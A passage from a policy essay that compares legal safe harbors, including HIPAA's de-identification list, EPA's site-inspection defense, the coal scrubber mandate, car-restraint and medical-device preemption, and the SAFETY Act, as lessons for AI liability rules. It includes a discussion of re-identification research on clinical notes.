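Defenders of the list point out that researchers have identified few people. Barth-Jones counts two out of 128,000 across two attacks on data that met the HIPAA standard. In Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, Deven McGraw, then a senior HHS privacy official, says that the standard was never meant to eliminate the risk of re-identification. Sweeney objects in the same article that the rule does not define an acceptable level of risk.

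Much of the disagreement is about which denominator to use. The eight matches in Maine are 3% of the people in the news stories, but about 1 in 13,000 of the hospitalizations in the database. Barth-Jones uses the second kind of figure for Washington State. That kind of figure is a poor measure of the risk to a patient whom someone is trying to identify, because the researchers never tried to identify most of the people in the database.

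The list probably works well enough for a typical patient against an attacker who is searching the data for anyone they can identify. It works much less well for someone with a rare condition or a hospital stay that others know about. Barth-Jones is right that Weld was atypical, but atypical patients are most at risk. They don't have to be famous, because, as Yoo and colleagues point out, an employer, relative or neighbor may know as much about a hospital stay as a newspaper reports.

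These tests measure the chance of a match, not how often anyone has used a match to harm a patient. Many states require recipients of hospital data to promise not to re-identify anyone, which can also discourage researchers from reporting weaknesses. There is little public record of whether the protection held, as with encrypted data that companies don't have to report losing.

### Why organizations choose the list

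The list is clear and easy to apply, and it requires no statistical modeling. *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a guide by the law firm Bricker Graydon, says the list is meant to provide a "simple, definitive method that does not require much judgment". *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018) adds that a method set by law reduces an organization's legal liability and reputational risk.

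Expert determination is more flexible and can preserve details that the list would remove, such as exact dates. The expert can delete risky values, replace them with ranges or change them slightly at random. The expert may also require that each combination of age, sex and ZIP code match at least *k* people, a standard called *k*-anonymity. Hunton's *HHS Publishes Guidance on How to De-Identify Protected Health Information*, another law firm's note, suggests the expert method for organizations whose data contains many dates and codes. But the organization has to find an expert, and there is no official qualification for one.

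There is little evidence on how often organizations use each method. Experts must show their analysis to HHS if asked, but HHS's guidance doesn't mention a duty to file it, so there are no obvious records to count. The list's influence is clearest in software. Researchers have spent two decades building programs to remove identifiers from doctors' notes, and *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) still describes the task as removing the identifiers on the HIPAA list or meeting an equivalent standard.

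### Differential privacy

The main alternative that the list does not mention is differential privacy, which computer scientists introduced in 2006. It is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person. Suppose two databases are identical except for one patient's record. A procedure *M* is differentially private if, for any set of possible results *S*,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*],

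where *D* and *D′* are the two databases, in either order. A smaller ε means more privacy. A hospital could meet this standard by adding random noise to the number of diabetes patients it reports. At ε = 0.1, including any one patient would raise the probability of a given result by at most about 11%.

New outside data can defeat a fixed list, but it does not weaken this guarantee, which holds whatever else an attacker knows. The method makes results less accurate, especially for small groups, and it suits published statistics better than individual medical records. A hospital can use it to generate artificial records, but a language model trained this way can still reproduce identifiers from the real notes, which would violate the HIPAA rule.

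HIPAA does not prohibit differential privacy, and an expert could approve data that uses it. But a hospital that made this extra effort would get the same exemption as one that deleted the 18 identifiers, which could lead to lock-in, as in the earlier model. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that the large market for de-identified notes discourages health institutions from adopting methods that might make the data less useful.

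The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence that the list slowed the adoption of differential privacy. The accuracy problem could explain the slow adoption by itself. The state hospital databases give some idea of what happens without the HIPAA rule. Of the 33 states that sold or shared this data in 2013, only three protected it as strictly as HIPAA requires. The comparison is imperfect because the states also did not face HIPAA's penalties. Still, it suggests that without the list, many organizations would have protected data less rather than adopted something better.

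### Language models and doctors' notes

HHS designed the list mainly for tables of data, but much of a medical record is free text. The rule also requires organizations to remove listed identifiers from text, which software does not do reliably. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* cites a trained model that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while older dictionary-based programs found 97%.

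Even perfect removal of the identifiers would leave clues to a patient's identity. A note might say that a patient is pregnant and rides horses competitively, which suggests a woman from a wealthy area. Jiang and colleagues tested whether a language model could use such clues in 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They removed identifiers from the notes with a standard program and trained a model to predict six facts about each patient or note: sex, borough, local income, type of insurance, and the year and month of the note. They then looked for patients who fit the predictions and picked one at random.

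At its best setting, the attack had a 0.34% chance of picking the right patient, or about 1 in 300. Guessing the most common value for each fact gave at most 0.0091%. The model also predicted a patient's borough nearly as well from stripped notes as from the originals. It scored 78 with the stripped notes and 83 with the full ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100. Predictions from the diagnosis alone scored 59.

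The 37-fold gap between the model and guessing is less impressive than it sounds. The guesses ignored the patient's sex and the year of the note, both of which the list allows a hospital to disclose. The researchers also assumed that the attacker had labeled notes to train on and a complete database of the hospital's patients, the sort of perfect register that Barth-Jones considers unrealistic.

In other ways the test understated the risk of re-identification. It used BERT, a 2018 model with 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A modern AI agent could also search the web for the patients who fit instead of picking one at random. The study shows that notes still carry identifying information after the listed identifiers are removed, but it doesn't measure how often a capable attacker would succeed today.

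The danger is probably greatest for patients with rare diseases. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) warns that a specialist hospital's name, a rare diagnosis and a treatment date can together identify a child with cancer. The list would reduce the date to a year, but it does not explicitly mention hospital names or diagnoses. The paper argues that the catch-all item covers these details. If so, an organization has to judge which combinations could identify a patient, and the list loses much of its appeal as a simple rule.

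### Keeping the list current

HHS interprets the "actual knowledge" condition narrowly, which limits how much it can help the list keep up with new methods of attack. Knowing about re-identification studies does not by itself give an organization actual knowledge that someone could identify its own patients. HHS reasons that a broader reading would defeat the purpose of a simple method. A hospital that reads Jiang and colleagues' results can therefore normally keep its exemption without changing anything.

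HHS can amend the list by regulation, without waiting for Congress, but the 18 items are still essentially those of the early 2000s. In August 2026 the department's guidance still included a list of 17 sparsely populated ZIP code areas from the 2000 census, although HHS had promised to update it when newer figures came out. HHS does tell organizations to use current census data instead. Expert determination can adapt more easily, and some experts put a time limit on their certificates because technology and outside data change.

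Both critics and defenders of the list want more controls on the people who receive the data. Jiang and colleagues want stricter vetting and regular audits for riskier data. Barth-Jones would require every recipient to agree not to re-identify patients, and not to link the data to other sources without a fresh check that it is still de-identified. HIPAA requires no such agreement under either de-identification method.

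## Environmental law: site inspections and smokestack scrubbers

One US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) safe harbor protects people who buy polluted land if they look into the land's history first. The EPA has kept this safe harbor far more current than HHS has kept its list of identifiers.

Under the Superfund law of 1980, the current owner of a contaminated site may have to pay for the cleanup even if someone else polluted it decades earlier. Buyers want protection from this liability, and they can get it by showing that they made "all appropriate inquiries" before the purchase. Because the owner has the burden of proof, this safe harbor works like an affirmative defense.

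Before 2002 the defense covered only buyers who had no reason to know about the pollution. A buyer whose inspection found pollution lost the defense by completing the purchase. In 2002 Congress extended the protection to buyers who find pollution and buy anyway, if they take reasonable steps to stop it from spreading. Like EPA's penalty relief for companies that report their own violations, the change made it less risky to discover a problem.

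### The inspection

The current rule, *Innocent Landowners, Standards for Conducting All Appropriate Inquiries* (eCFR), divides the work between the buyer and an "environmental professional", such as a licensed engineer with three years of relevant experience.

1. The professional interviews the current owner and the main occupants, and earlier ones if necessary.
2. The professional uses historical sources, such as old maps and aerial photographs, to work out what people used the land for.
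3. The professional checks government records for spills, waste disposal and past cleanups on the site and nearby.
4. The professional visits the site and looks over the neighboring properties.
5. The buyer checks for cleanup liens, which are legal claims on the property for cleanup costs. The buyer also considers whether the price is suspiciously low for clean land.
6. The professional signs a report that says whether there are signs of contamination and which information is missing.

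All of this must happen within a year before the purchase, and the interviews, record checks and site visit must happen within 180 days before it. Nobody has to test the soil or water. If an old map shows a dry cleaner on the site in 1962, the report should warn that solvent may have leaked into the ground, but the buyer decides whether to drill to check.

This is a process rule because a buyer qualifies by making the inquiries, regardless of the results. The buyer can follow E1527, a site inspection standard from the private organization ASTM International, instead of working from EPA's text, and EPA will accept the result.

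The inspection is now a normal part of commercial property deals. *EPA Updates Standards and Practices for All Appropriate Inquiries (AAI)* (Potash, Marnitz and colleagues, 2022) calls it "a critical step" in buying or leasing property. It is hard to say how much of this the safe harbor caused, but the law probably did more to standardize the inspection than to create demand for it. ASTM was already revising its standard in 1997 and 2000, according to slides from the Maryland Department of Planning (2022), several years before EPA first accepted an edition in 2005. Buyers and their banks also have their own reasons to avoid polluted land.

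An inspection also doesn't clean up the site, so if the safe harbor reduces harm, it does so indirectly, by making people willing to buy and redevelop land that would otherwise sit unused.

### What the inspection leaves out

The inspection only has to cover substances that the Superfund law lists as hazardous. That excludes petroleum, although local governments that use certain federal grants to inspect land have to check for it too. It also excluded all PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals found in firefighting foam and nonstick coatings, until EPA listed two of the best known, PFOA and PFOS, in 2024. Before then, a buyer could get a clean report on an old firefighting training ground even if its groundwater was contaminated with PFAS.

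The 2021 edition of E1527 mentions such "emerging contaminants", but only as an optional topic outside the standard's scope. One commenter told EPA that even this mention might expose landowners to liability too early. EPA answered in *Standards and Practices for All Appropriate Inquiries* (2022) that an industry standard may cover more than the rule requires. Buyers who want only the legal protection have little reason to pay for the extra work, so the inspection tends to find the dangers that the law already recognizes.

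### Replacing an old edition

ASTM revises E1527 every several years, and EPA then decides whether the new edition satisfies its rule. In March 2022 EPA tried to accept the 2021 edition through a fast procedure it uses when it expects no opposition. It planned to keep accepting the 2013 edition. Critics objected, and EPA withdrew the new rule in May.

Most of the thirteen comments supported the new edition. The main complaint was that EPA would keep accepting the old one, which ASTM was about to retire. Buyers would then have to compare bids for inspections under two different standards. EPA agreed, and its final rule in December 2022 accepted the 2021 edition from February 13, 2023, and stopped accepting the 2013 edition a year later. In 2024 it replaced its standard for forest and rural land, also with a year's overlap.

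The overlap lets buyers finish inspections that are already under way, and the fixed end date forces everyone else to switch. Without an end date, the cheaper edition could stay in use indefinitely. Some evidence suggests that EPA's approval affects when people switch. In a September 2022 survey by LightBox, a company that serves this industry, 28% of environmental professionals were waiting for EPA to recognize the 2021 edition before using it, while 31% already used only that edition.

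EPA took a little over a year to accept the new edition, far less time than California needed to fix its encryption exemption. It helped that a private body was doing the technical work and that EPA could approve that work without a new statute.

The procedure has two weaknesses as a safeguard against lock-in. EPA takes no comments on the standard's content and refers people who want changes to ASTM. Industry professionals also help write the standard, so the people who sell inspections have a say in what an inspection includes.

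The more serious weakness is that a new edition doesn't raise the legal minimum. Buyers can ignore ASTM and follow EPA's own rule, whose basic design dates from 2005, and EPA says there are "no legally significant differences" between the two. If cheap sensors made it easy to test soil on every site, ASTM could require the test in its next edition, but a buyer could skip it and get the same protection by following EPA's rule. The procedure removes outdated versions of the inspection, but EPA would have to change its rule to replace the inspection with something better.

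### The scrubber requirement

The scrubber requirement for coal power plants was a mandate, not a safe harbor. A utility that built a new plant without a scrubber would normally have broken the law, while a land buyer who skips the inspection only gives up a legal defense. The requirement is still useful because it favored one technique for more than a decade before a rule about results replaced it, which lets researchers compare what people invented under each.

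Burning coal releases sulfur dioxide, which harms the lungs and causes acid rain. A scrubber is a chemical plant beside the smokestack that removes the gas from the exhaust. Utilities can also reduce emissions by burning coal with less sulfur or by washing the coal first. Washing means crushing the coal and rinsing out heavy fragments that contain sulfur, which removes 20% to 40% of the sulfur.

EPA's first national sulfur dioxide limit for new plants, set in 1971, was a performance rule. A plant could emit up to 1.2 pounds per million British thermal units (BTU) of heat from its coal, and the utility could choose how to meet the limit. Most chose low-sulfur coal, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Clean Air Act, the Electric Utilities, and the Coal Market* (1982).

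The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act required new plants to cut emissions by a percentage of what the untreated coal would have produced. Resources' *Environmental Rule Making in Action* pointed out at the time that plants would have to remove some sulfur from all coal, however clean. EPA's final rule in 1979 kept the old limit and also required plants to remove 90% of the sulfur dioxide, or 70% if their emissions were very low, which in practice meant installing a scrubber.

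The Budget Office's figures for a 500-megawatt plant show how odd the effects of requiring scrubbers could be. Without controls, the plant could emit about 92,000 tons of sulfur dioxide a year from high-sulfur coal, or 7,700 tons from low-sulfur coal. A scrubber that removed 90% would cut the high-sulfur figure to 9,200 tons. The plant would then comply, even though it would emit more than a noncompliant plant burning low-sulfur coal without a scrubber. The requirement still reduced pollution, because adding a 70% scrubber to the low-sulfur plant would cut its emissions to about 2,300 tons, but the money might have been better spent elsewhere.

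### How the requirement passed

The best-known account is *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) by the legal scholars Ackerman and Hassler, who described the law in their subtitle as a "Multibillion-Dollar Bail-Out for High-Sulfur Coal Producers". Much of the coal in the Midwest and Appalachia is high in sulfur, while western coal is mostly low. The 1971 limit gave eastern utilities a reason to buy western coal, but that reason would largely disappear if every new plant needed a scrubber anyway.

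High-sulfur coal producers had been fighting for weaker pollution limits. According to Ackerman and Hassler, they now backed the most expensive way of meeting the limits, which put them on the same side as environmental groups. The environmentalists wanted to protect the clean air of the West and distrusted utilities, which had been building taller smokestacks that spread the pollution instead of reducing it. Congressional staff wrote much of the crucial language while the utilities were busy fighting other parts of the bill. Hardly anyone in Congress asked whether universal scrubbing was a good way to clean the air.

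Ackerman and Hassler concluded that the decision would cost the public tens of billions of dollars for results that other methods could achieve faster and more cheaply. According to Brady's (1982) review of the book, they drew the general lesson that Congress should tell an agency what ends to reach and hold it to a deadline, because choosing the means requires judgments that Congress is badly placed to make.

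In *Comment on Beyond the New Deal*, Smith and Randle replied to an earlier article version of Ackerman and Hassler's argument. Smith was an EPA official and Randle a former one, but they wrote in a private capacity. They objected that Ackerman and Hassler had mostly attacked EPA's 1978 proposal, which would have required 90% removal almost everywhere. The final rule named no technology, and its 70% option allowed "dry" scrubbers, which they expected to meet the standard at about a third less cost than the usual wet kind. They projected that by 1995 national emissions from power plants would be 14% lower than under the 1971 limit, and lower in every region.

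They also argued that scrubbers were easier to police. A utility that has paid for a scrubber has less to gain from cheating than one that can save money by burning cheaper, dirtier coal. They doubted that washing coal was cheaper than scrubbing, since washing cost $200 to $2,800 per ton of sulfur dioxide removed, compared with $330 to $1,030 for scrubbing eastern coal.

Smith and Randle were right that the final rule was more flexible than the proposal, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 1981. But the Budget Office's study a year later supports Ackerman and Hassler on the main point. It still described the rule as making scrubbers mandatory, and compared the rule's projected results for 2000 with those of other policies.

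| Policy | National emissions (million tons a year) | Utilities' annual control costs | Cost per extra ton removed | Western coal shipped east (million tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 limit | 22.8 | $9.8 billion | – | 151 |
| 1979 rule | 21.0 | $14.1 billion | $2,411 | 127 |
| Same total, with trading between old and new plants | 21.0 | $10.8 billion | $550 | 149 |

Trading would have achieved the same total for less than a quarter of the extra cost. These projections depend on the model. The Budget Office expected the 1979 rule to cut emissions by 1.8 million tons a year compared with the 1971 limit, about half of what Smith and Randle had projected for 1995. Even so, only a very large error would close a cost gap of more than four to one.

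The rule was not expected to help high-sulfur coal much either. The Budget Office projected that the rule would keep 24 million tons of western coal a year out of eastern markets, when annual national production would be about 1.9 billion tons. Western coal was cheaper to mine, and its share would keep growing.

Reason's *Political Pollution*, a review of the book, explains another criticism, that expensive rules for new plants would keep old, dirtier ones running. This seems to have happened. Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke later found that utilities kept old coal plants open decades longer than Congress had expected, according to NYU Law's *A Law's Tragic Flaw*. Scrubbers were only part of the reason. The law had exempted old plants from the national limits for new ones since 1970, and Revesz and Lienke also blame loopholes and weak enforcement.

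### What people invented under each rule

In 1990 Congress repealed the 90% requirement and adopted emissions trading. From 1995 the dirtiest plants needed an allowance for each ton of sulfur dioxide they emitted, and they could sell any allowances they had left over. Utilities could again use any method to cut emissions. In 1995 about 55% of the reduction came from changing fuels, mainly to low-sulfur coal, and 45% from scrubbers.

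*Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp 2001), a working paper published in a journal in 2003, compared invention before and after the change. Economists generally expected trading to encourage more invention than a mandate. But patents on controlling sulfur dioxide had peaked well before 1990 and did not recover, so Popp asked whether the kind of invention being patented had changed. The data covered 180 scrubbers that began operating between 1973 and 1997.

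| Share of sulfur dioxide removed | Scrubbers under the 1971 limit | Under the scrubber requirement | After the 1990 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 90% | 55% | 39% | 4% |
| Exactly 90% | 29% | 44% | 12% |
| More than 90% | 16% | 17% | 85% |

Under the requirement, the most common result was exactly 90%, and few utilities went further. To find out how much of the later improvement came from new inventions, Popp estimated the stock of knowledge available in each year *t*:

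*K*ₜ = Σₛ *e*^(−0.1*s*) (1 − *e*^(−0.25(*s*+1))) *PAT*ₜ₋ₛ,

where *PAT*ₜ₋ₛ is the number of relevant patents granted *s* years earlier. The first factor makes a patent count for less as it goes out of date, and the second makes it count for more as the idea spreads. A new patent starts with a weight of 22%, peaks at 48% after four years and then fades.

Popp then estimated how this stock affected new scrubbers, adjusting for the price of low-sulfur coal, the sulfur content of the plant's coal, and the regulations the plant faced. Patents from before 1990 had no detectable effect on how much sulfur dioxide a scrubber removed. Each patent from the 1990s raised the share removed by about 0.024 percentage points after four years. At 66 patents a year, each year's inventions raised the share by about 1.6 points.

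Each of the earlier patents cut a scrubber's annual running costs, which averaged $3 million, by about $4,100 after four years. Patents from the 1990s cut them by about $6,400 each in the main estimate, so the savings produced under the mandate continued under trading.

Under the mandate, a utility saved money by buying a cheaper scrubber but gained nothing by buying one that removed 95% rather than 90%. Under trading, raising removal from 90% to 95% at the high-sulfur plant described earlier would free about 4,600 allowances a year. At roughly $100 each, a price allowances sometimes sold for in the 1990s, they would be worth about $460,000.

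The general pattern is more reliable than the exact estimates. The last group has only 26 scrubbers, which started up in just seven different years. Popp's measure of post-1990 knowledge rose throughout that period, so it could pick up the effect of anything else that was improving. The utilities that installed scrubbers after 1990 also differed from earlier ones, in that most had chosen scrubbers over cleaner coal and they probably had the most to gain from a good one. The cost estimates also look too large, since at 71 patents a year they imply that each year's inventions cut running costs by nearly 10%.

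Popp checked one objection, that the older inventions were good but utilities had no reason to use them until 1990. Even when the model allowed 17 years for patents to reach their full effect, pre-1990 patents made almost no difference to removal.

The mandate at least required scrubbers to remove a set share of the pollution. A safe harbor that rewards a company just for having a device would give inventors even less reason to improve it. In the earlier model, a harbor removes 80% of a liability of 100. Cutting the chance of harm by one percentage point would save the company 1 without the harbor but only 0.20 with it, while cutting the cost of the listed technique by 1 would still save it 1. If a law protected AI companies for running a monitor on their models, monitors would probably get cheaper rather than better.

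Measuring results does not fully solve this if the reward stops at a threshold, as it did at 90%. Emissions trading avoided the problem by paying for every additional ton of sulfur dioxide removed, which was possible because instruments in a smokestack can measure the gas continuously.

Later research on nitrogen oxides, another pollutant from coal plants, is more favorable to strict rules. Hounshell and co-authors found that in Japan, Germany and the United States, new control technologies appeared only after governments imposed strict regulations. The costs of highly effective equipment then fell with each generation. In another study of these technologies, Popp found that inventors responded to their own country's regulations and not to foreign ones, although American inventors built on earlier foreign patents. A strict rule can therefore prompt invention where there was little reason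 for it before, even if it also limits what inventors try to improve.

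## Product law: car restraints, medical devices and anti-terrorism technology

Under the scrubber requirement, a utility gained nothing by removing more than 90% of the sulfur dioxide. Product law usually gives companies more reason to exceed the minimum, because a company that followed every safety regulation can still lose a lawsuit. In the regulatory compliance defense, a company argues that following the regulations should protect it from liability. Most American courts treat compliance as relevant but not conclusive evidence of care, much as California's rule on AI audits treats an audit.

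Congress has departed from this approach for some products. Federal law has at times shielded carmakers, medical device makers and sellers of anti-terrorism technology, each on a different condition.

### Custom and compliance as evidence

The leading case on industry custom is a 1932 case about tugs that missed a storm warning. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper* reprints much of the opinion. The tugs' only radios belonged to crew members and did not work. Two coal barges they were towing sank off New Jersey, while four other tows had taken shelter, partly because of an earlier forecast.

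Only one company on the coast regularly equipped its tugs with radios, but a good set was cheap and fairly reliable. Judge Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt new devices. He also reasoned that when some owners have thought a device necessary, a court can conclude that they were right. One early adopter can therefore expose its competitors to lawsuits. Plaintiffs' lawyers still use the case this way. In 2019 Trial Magazine cited it when urging lawyers to consider suing carmakers that had not made collision-avoidance systems standard.

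Courts treat regulations in much the same way. Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, traces the rule to an 1892 Supreme Court case about a railroad crossing, which held that no legislature or commission could decide in advance how much care every crossing would need. The modern version is section 4 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. A product that violates a safety regulation is defective. Compliance counts in the maker's favor, but a court can still find a defect, because most regulations set only a "floor of safety". (EU product law gives more credit for compliance, since it presumes that a product built to a harmonized standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.)

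Breaking the rule settles the case, but following it does not. Geistfeld's explanation is that regulations often deal with only some of a product's risks. Courts ask whether a precaution costs less than the harm it would prevent, or *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the precaution's burden, *P* the chance of harm and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a regulation requires a guard that costs 3 and prevents 5 of expected harm from one risk. A better guard costs 8 and also prevents 6 of expected harm from a second risk, which the regulator did not consider. A maker that skipped the required guard was careless, because 3 is less than 5. A maker that installed it may also have been careless, because the better guard would have prevented 6 more of expected harm for an extra 5.

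Critics have long wanted compliance with regulation to be a stronger defense. A 1991 study for the American Law Institute argued that regulators have more expertise than juries and can look beyond a single accident, and that lawsuits on top of regulation can deter useful activities. Opponents answered that regulators make mistakes too. Geistfeld thinks courts already handle this reasonably by accepting compliance as a full defense if the agency considered all the relevant risks and precautions and set the best level of safety rather than a minimum. The same test would be useful for AI. A developer that complies with a rule about whether its model helps people make weapons may not have protected the model from theft, so compliance with that rule should not be a defense if the model is stolen.

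The ordinary rule preserves some incentive to exceed the minimum. Suppose a regulation required the listed technique in the earlier model. A company facing a liability of 100 would still save 2 by switching to the better technique at the same price, but it would save nothing if compliance were a complete defense. In a negligence case, the incentive ends once the company is sure that a court would find its precautions sufficient. Companies are often unsure, which encourages extra care but makes it hard to plan.

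### Car restraints

In 1983 only 14% of American drivers wore seat belts, although a lap-and-shoulder belt cut the risk of death in the front seats by 45%. Both figures come from the *Third Report to Congress* by NHTSA, the Department of Transportation's road safety agency. The department wanted "passive" restraints, which work without effort by the occupant. The main options were automatic belts, which move into place by themselves, and airbags.

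In 1972 the Department of Transportation approved ignition interlocks, which kept a car from starting until the occupant buckled up. The public disliked them so much that in 1974 Congress barred the department from accepting them as a way to comply.

The Department of Transportation's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection*, issued in 1984, was more cautious. It required passive restraints in 10% of a company's 1987 cars, 25% of its 1988 cars, 40% of its 1989 cars and all cars after that. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed seat belt laws first. Carmakers could choose the type of restraint, but the rule encouraged alternatives to automatic belts by counting a car with an airbag or another non-belt technology as 1.5 cars during the phase-in. A company that built 300,000 cars in 1987 could comply by putting automatic belts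 in 30,000 of them or airbags in 20,000.

The department had several reasons not to require airbags in every car. It feared another public backlash, and it knew that airbags could injure children and others who were out of position. Owners might not pay to replace an airbag after a crash. Allowing a mix of devices would show which worked best and give companies time to develop cheaper and safer ones.

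The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Geier v American Honda Motor Co* (2000) on the basis of this policy. Alexis Geier was seriously injured when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree. She was wearing her seat belt, but she argued that the car's design was defective because it had no airbag. Honda had complied with the standard, which covered only some of its cars that year.

The dispute was about preemption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law, including state tort law. The federal car safety statute says that complying with a standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law", which seems to rule out a compliance defense. The Court still blocked the suit, by five votes to four, holding that the clause does not protect lawsuits that conflict with the purpose of a federal standard. A legal duty to install airbags would have defeated both the mix of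 devices and the gradual phase-in. An ordinary minimum standard, such as a federal rule on braking performance, would not block a claim that a car should have had antilock brakes.

Eleven years later, the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011). Thanh Williamson died in a head-on collision while wearing a lap belt in the rear aisle seat of a 1993 minivan. Two relatives wearing lap-and-shoulder belts survived. The 1989 version of the standard required lap-and-shoulder belts beside the rear doors but let companies install either type in inner seats. Mazda argued that, as in *Geier*, a lawsuit could not take away a choice the regulation had given it.

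The Court found that the department had not required lap-and-shoulder belts mainly because they cost more in inner seats, and those costs were falling. Unlike in Geier, the department had no interest in a mix of devices. It believed that lap-and-shoulder belts were safer and that people would accept them, and it encouraged companies to install them in aisle seats where they could. The Court reasoned that most safety regulations involve some judgment about cost, so if that were enough to block lawsuits, almost every minimum standard would become a maximum. The government had also told the Court that Geier's suit would interfere with its policy, but it said that the Williamsons' suit would not.

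Federal law blocked a lawsuit where giving manufacturers a choice of technique was part of the safety policy, and allowed one where regulators had permitted the choice because of cost. The distinction makes sense, but it is hard to plan around. Mazda learned 18 years after building the minivan that the standard did not protect it. Regulators who want to keep several techniques in use could avoid this problem by stating in the rule whether it blocks lawsuits.

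### What the choice of restraints achieved

Most carmakers at first met the 1984 standard with automatic belts, the less ambitious option. But they began fitting driver airbags in large numbers by the 1990 model year, and by 1991 airbags seemed to have become the preferred option, according to NHTSA. Congress then passed a law that year making them mandatory.

The mix also produced the comparison the department had wanted. Automatic belts, when used, reduced drivers' risk of serious injury by an estimated 49%, compared with about 64% for ordinary lap-and-shoulder belts, with or without an airbag. As the department had feared, front-seat passengers under 13 were more likely to die in frontal crashes in cars with passenger airbags than in similar cars without them. If courts had required airbags in every car in 1987, more children would probably have died before carmakers understood the danger.

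It is less clear how much the shield from lawsuits contributed. *Geier* came long after carmakers had made these decisions, although federal appeals courts had been blocking such suits since 1988. Airbags spread during those years even though the threat of lawsuits was limited. The phase-in, the extra credit for airbags and demand from buyers may have mattered more. The shield was also very broad for its purpose, since it protected even a car with none of the devices the department was trying to promote. A rule could more directly keep several techniques in use by protecting only products that used at least one of them.

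### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets new medical devices onto the market in two main ways, and only the stricter one, premarket approval, protects the maker from most lawsuits. In premarket approval, the FDA reviews a device's design, labeling and manufacturing and decides whether there is "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective. Congress created this process in 1976 for the riskiest devices, such as replacement heart valves.

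The easier route is for devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already exempt from approval, originally a device sold before 1976. Congress wanted to keep makers of old devices from having a monopoly while new ones waited for approval, and to get improvements to the market quickly. This exception became the normal route even for high-risk devices, as the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). By 1983, about 1,000 of the 1,100 high-risk devices introduced since 1976 had used it.

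| | Premarket approval | Substantial equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| What the FDA reviews | Safety and effectiveness | Similarity to an older device |
| Average review time | 1,200 hours | 20 hours |
| Cost per device, 1995 figures | $111,000 to $828,000 | $50 to $2,000 |
| Devices authorized in 2005 | 32 | 3,148 |
| Lawsuits over the design | Mostly barred | Allowed |

The cost figures are from the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The 2005 figures overstate the difference for risky devices because the equivalence route also covers many simpler products.

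Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, and her doctor blamed a defective lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. Less than two months after Medtronic applied, the FDA had found the lead equivalent to older ones, but it had warned that this was not an endorsement of the lead's safety. In *Lohr*, the Supreme Court let her sue. Federal law bars states from adding to the federal safety requirements for a device, but the FDA had never required this lead to have any particular design.

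In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result for an approved device. A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery. The doctor had inflated it to 10 atmospheres, although its label gave a limit of eight and advised against using it in arteries like Riegel's. The FDA had approved the catheter's design and label, and the maker could not depart from them in any way that affected safety. The Court held that a state jury could not demand a different design. The vote was eight to one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*. Approval protects the maker only from claims that would add to the federal requirements, and the Court left open claims that a maker had violated the FDA's own rules.

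The two cases fit Geistfeld's test well, because the government gives up most of the protection that lawsuits provide only after examining the specific product. This approach is also close to Schwartzstein and Shleifer's proposal for a regulator that assesses companies in advance and limits the liability of those it finds safe. The main drawback is the staff time required. At 1,200 hours each, reviewing the 3,148 devices authorized by the easier route in 2005 would have taken nearly 3.8 million hours, or about 1,900 people working full time for a year.

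### How each route affects design changes

Premarket approval can slow improvement. A maker needs the FDA's permission for any change that would affect safety or effectiveness, and the agency judges the new version by largely the same criteria as the original. The old version keeps its protection from lawsuits in the meantime. A maker that finds a somewhat safer design therefore has to pay for another review and gets no extra protection in return.

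Makers still change devices after approval, however. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014) counted 77 original approvals of pacemakers and similar implants between 1979 and 2012, and 5,829 approved supplements to them. Over a third of the supplements changed the design or materials, though the count leaves out any improvements that makers never attempted. The FDA can also withdraw approval, and makers must report new studies, deaths and serious injuries to it. From these reports, the agency can learn that an approved design has become outdated or was never safe, whereas HIPAA's list of identifiers has no similar mechanism.

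The equivalence route creates the opposite incentives. It is quick, and makers can still be sued, so they have a reason to make their devices safer. But the FDA compares the new device with an old one, even if the old one is unsafe, and a design that differs too much from the old one may need full approval. This rewards small changes over new approaches. An AI safe harbor for any model "equivalent" to an earlier approved one would have the same weakness, and equivalence would be harder to judge because two models with similar designs can behave very differently.

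The popularity of the cheaper route suggests that most makers did not think protection from lawsuits was worth the cost of full approval. The evidence is limited because the 2005 figures predate *Riegel* and makers of low-risk devices had little reason to seek full approval anyway.

### The SAFETY Act

After the September 11 attacks, companies worried that they could be liable if a security product failed to stop an attack. Congress responded with the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies (SAFETY) Act of 2002. A company can ask the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to review a specific technology (a device, service or software). The law lists no approved techniques. DHS considers, among other things, whether the technology works, how large the potential liability is, and whether the company would be likely to hold it back without liability protection.

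There are two main levels of protection, both for lawsuits arising from an act of terrorism.

- **Designation** caps the seller's liability at an amount of insurance that DHS sets. It also rules out punitive damages.
- **Certification** requires a further finding that the technology will perform as intended and is safe to use. The seller then gets a presumption that it has a complete defense, which a plaintiff can defeat only by showing fraud or willful misconduct in the application.

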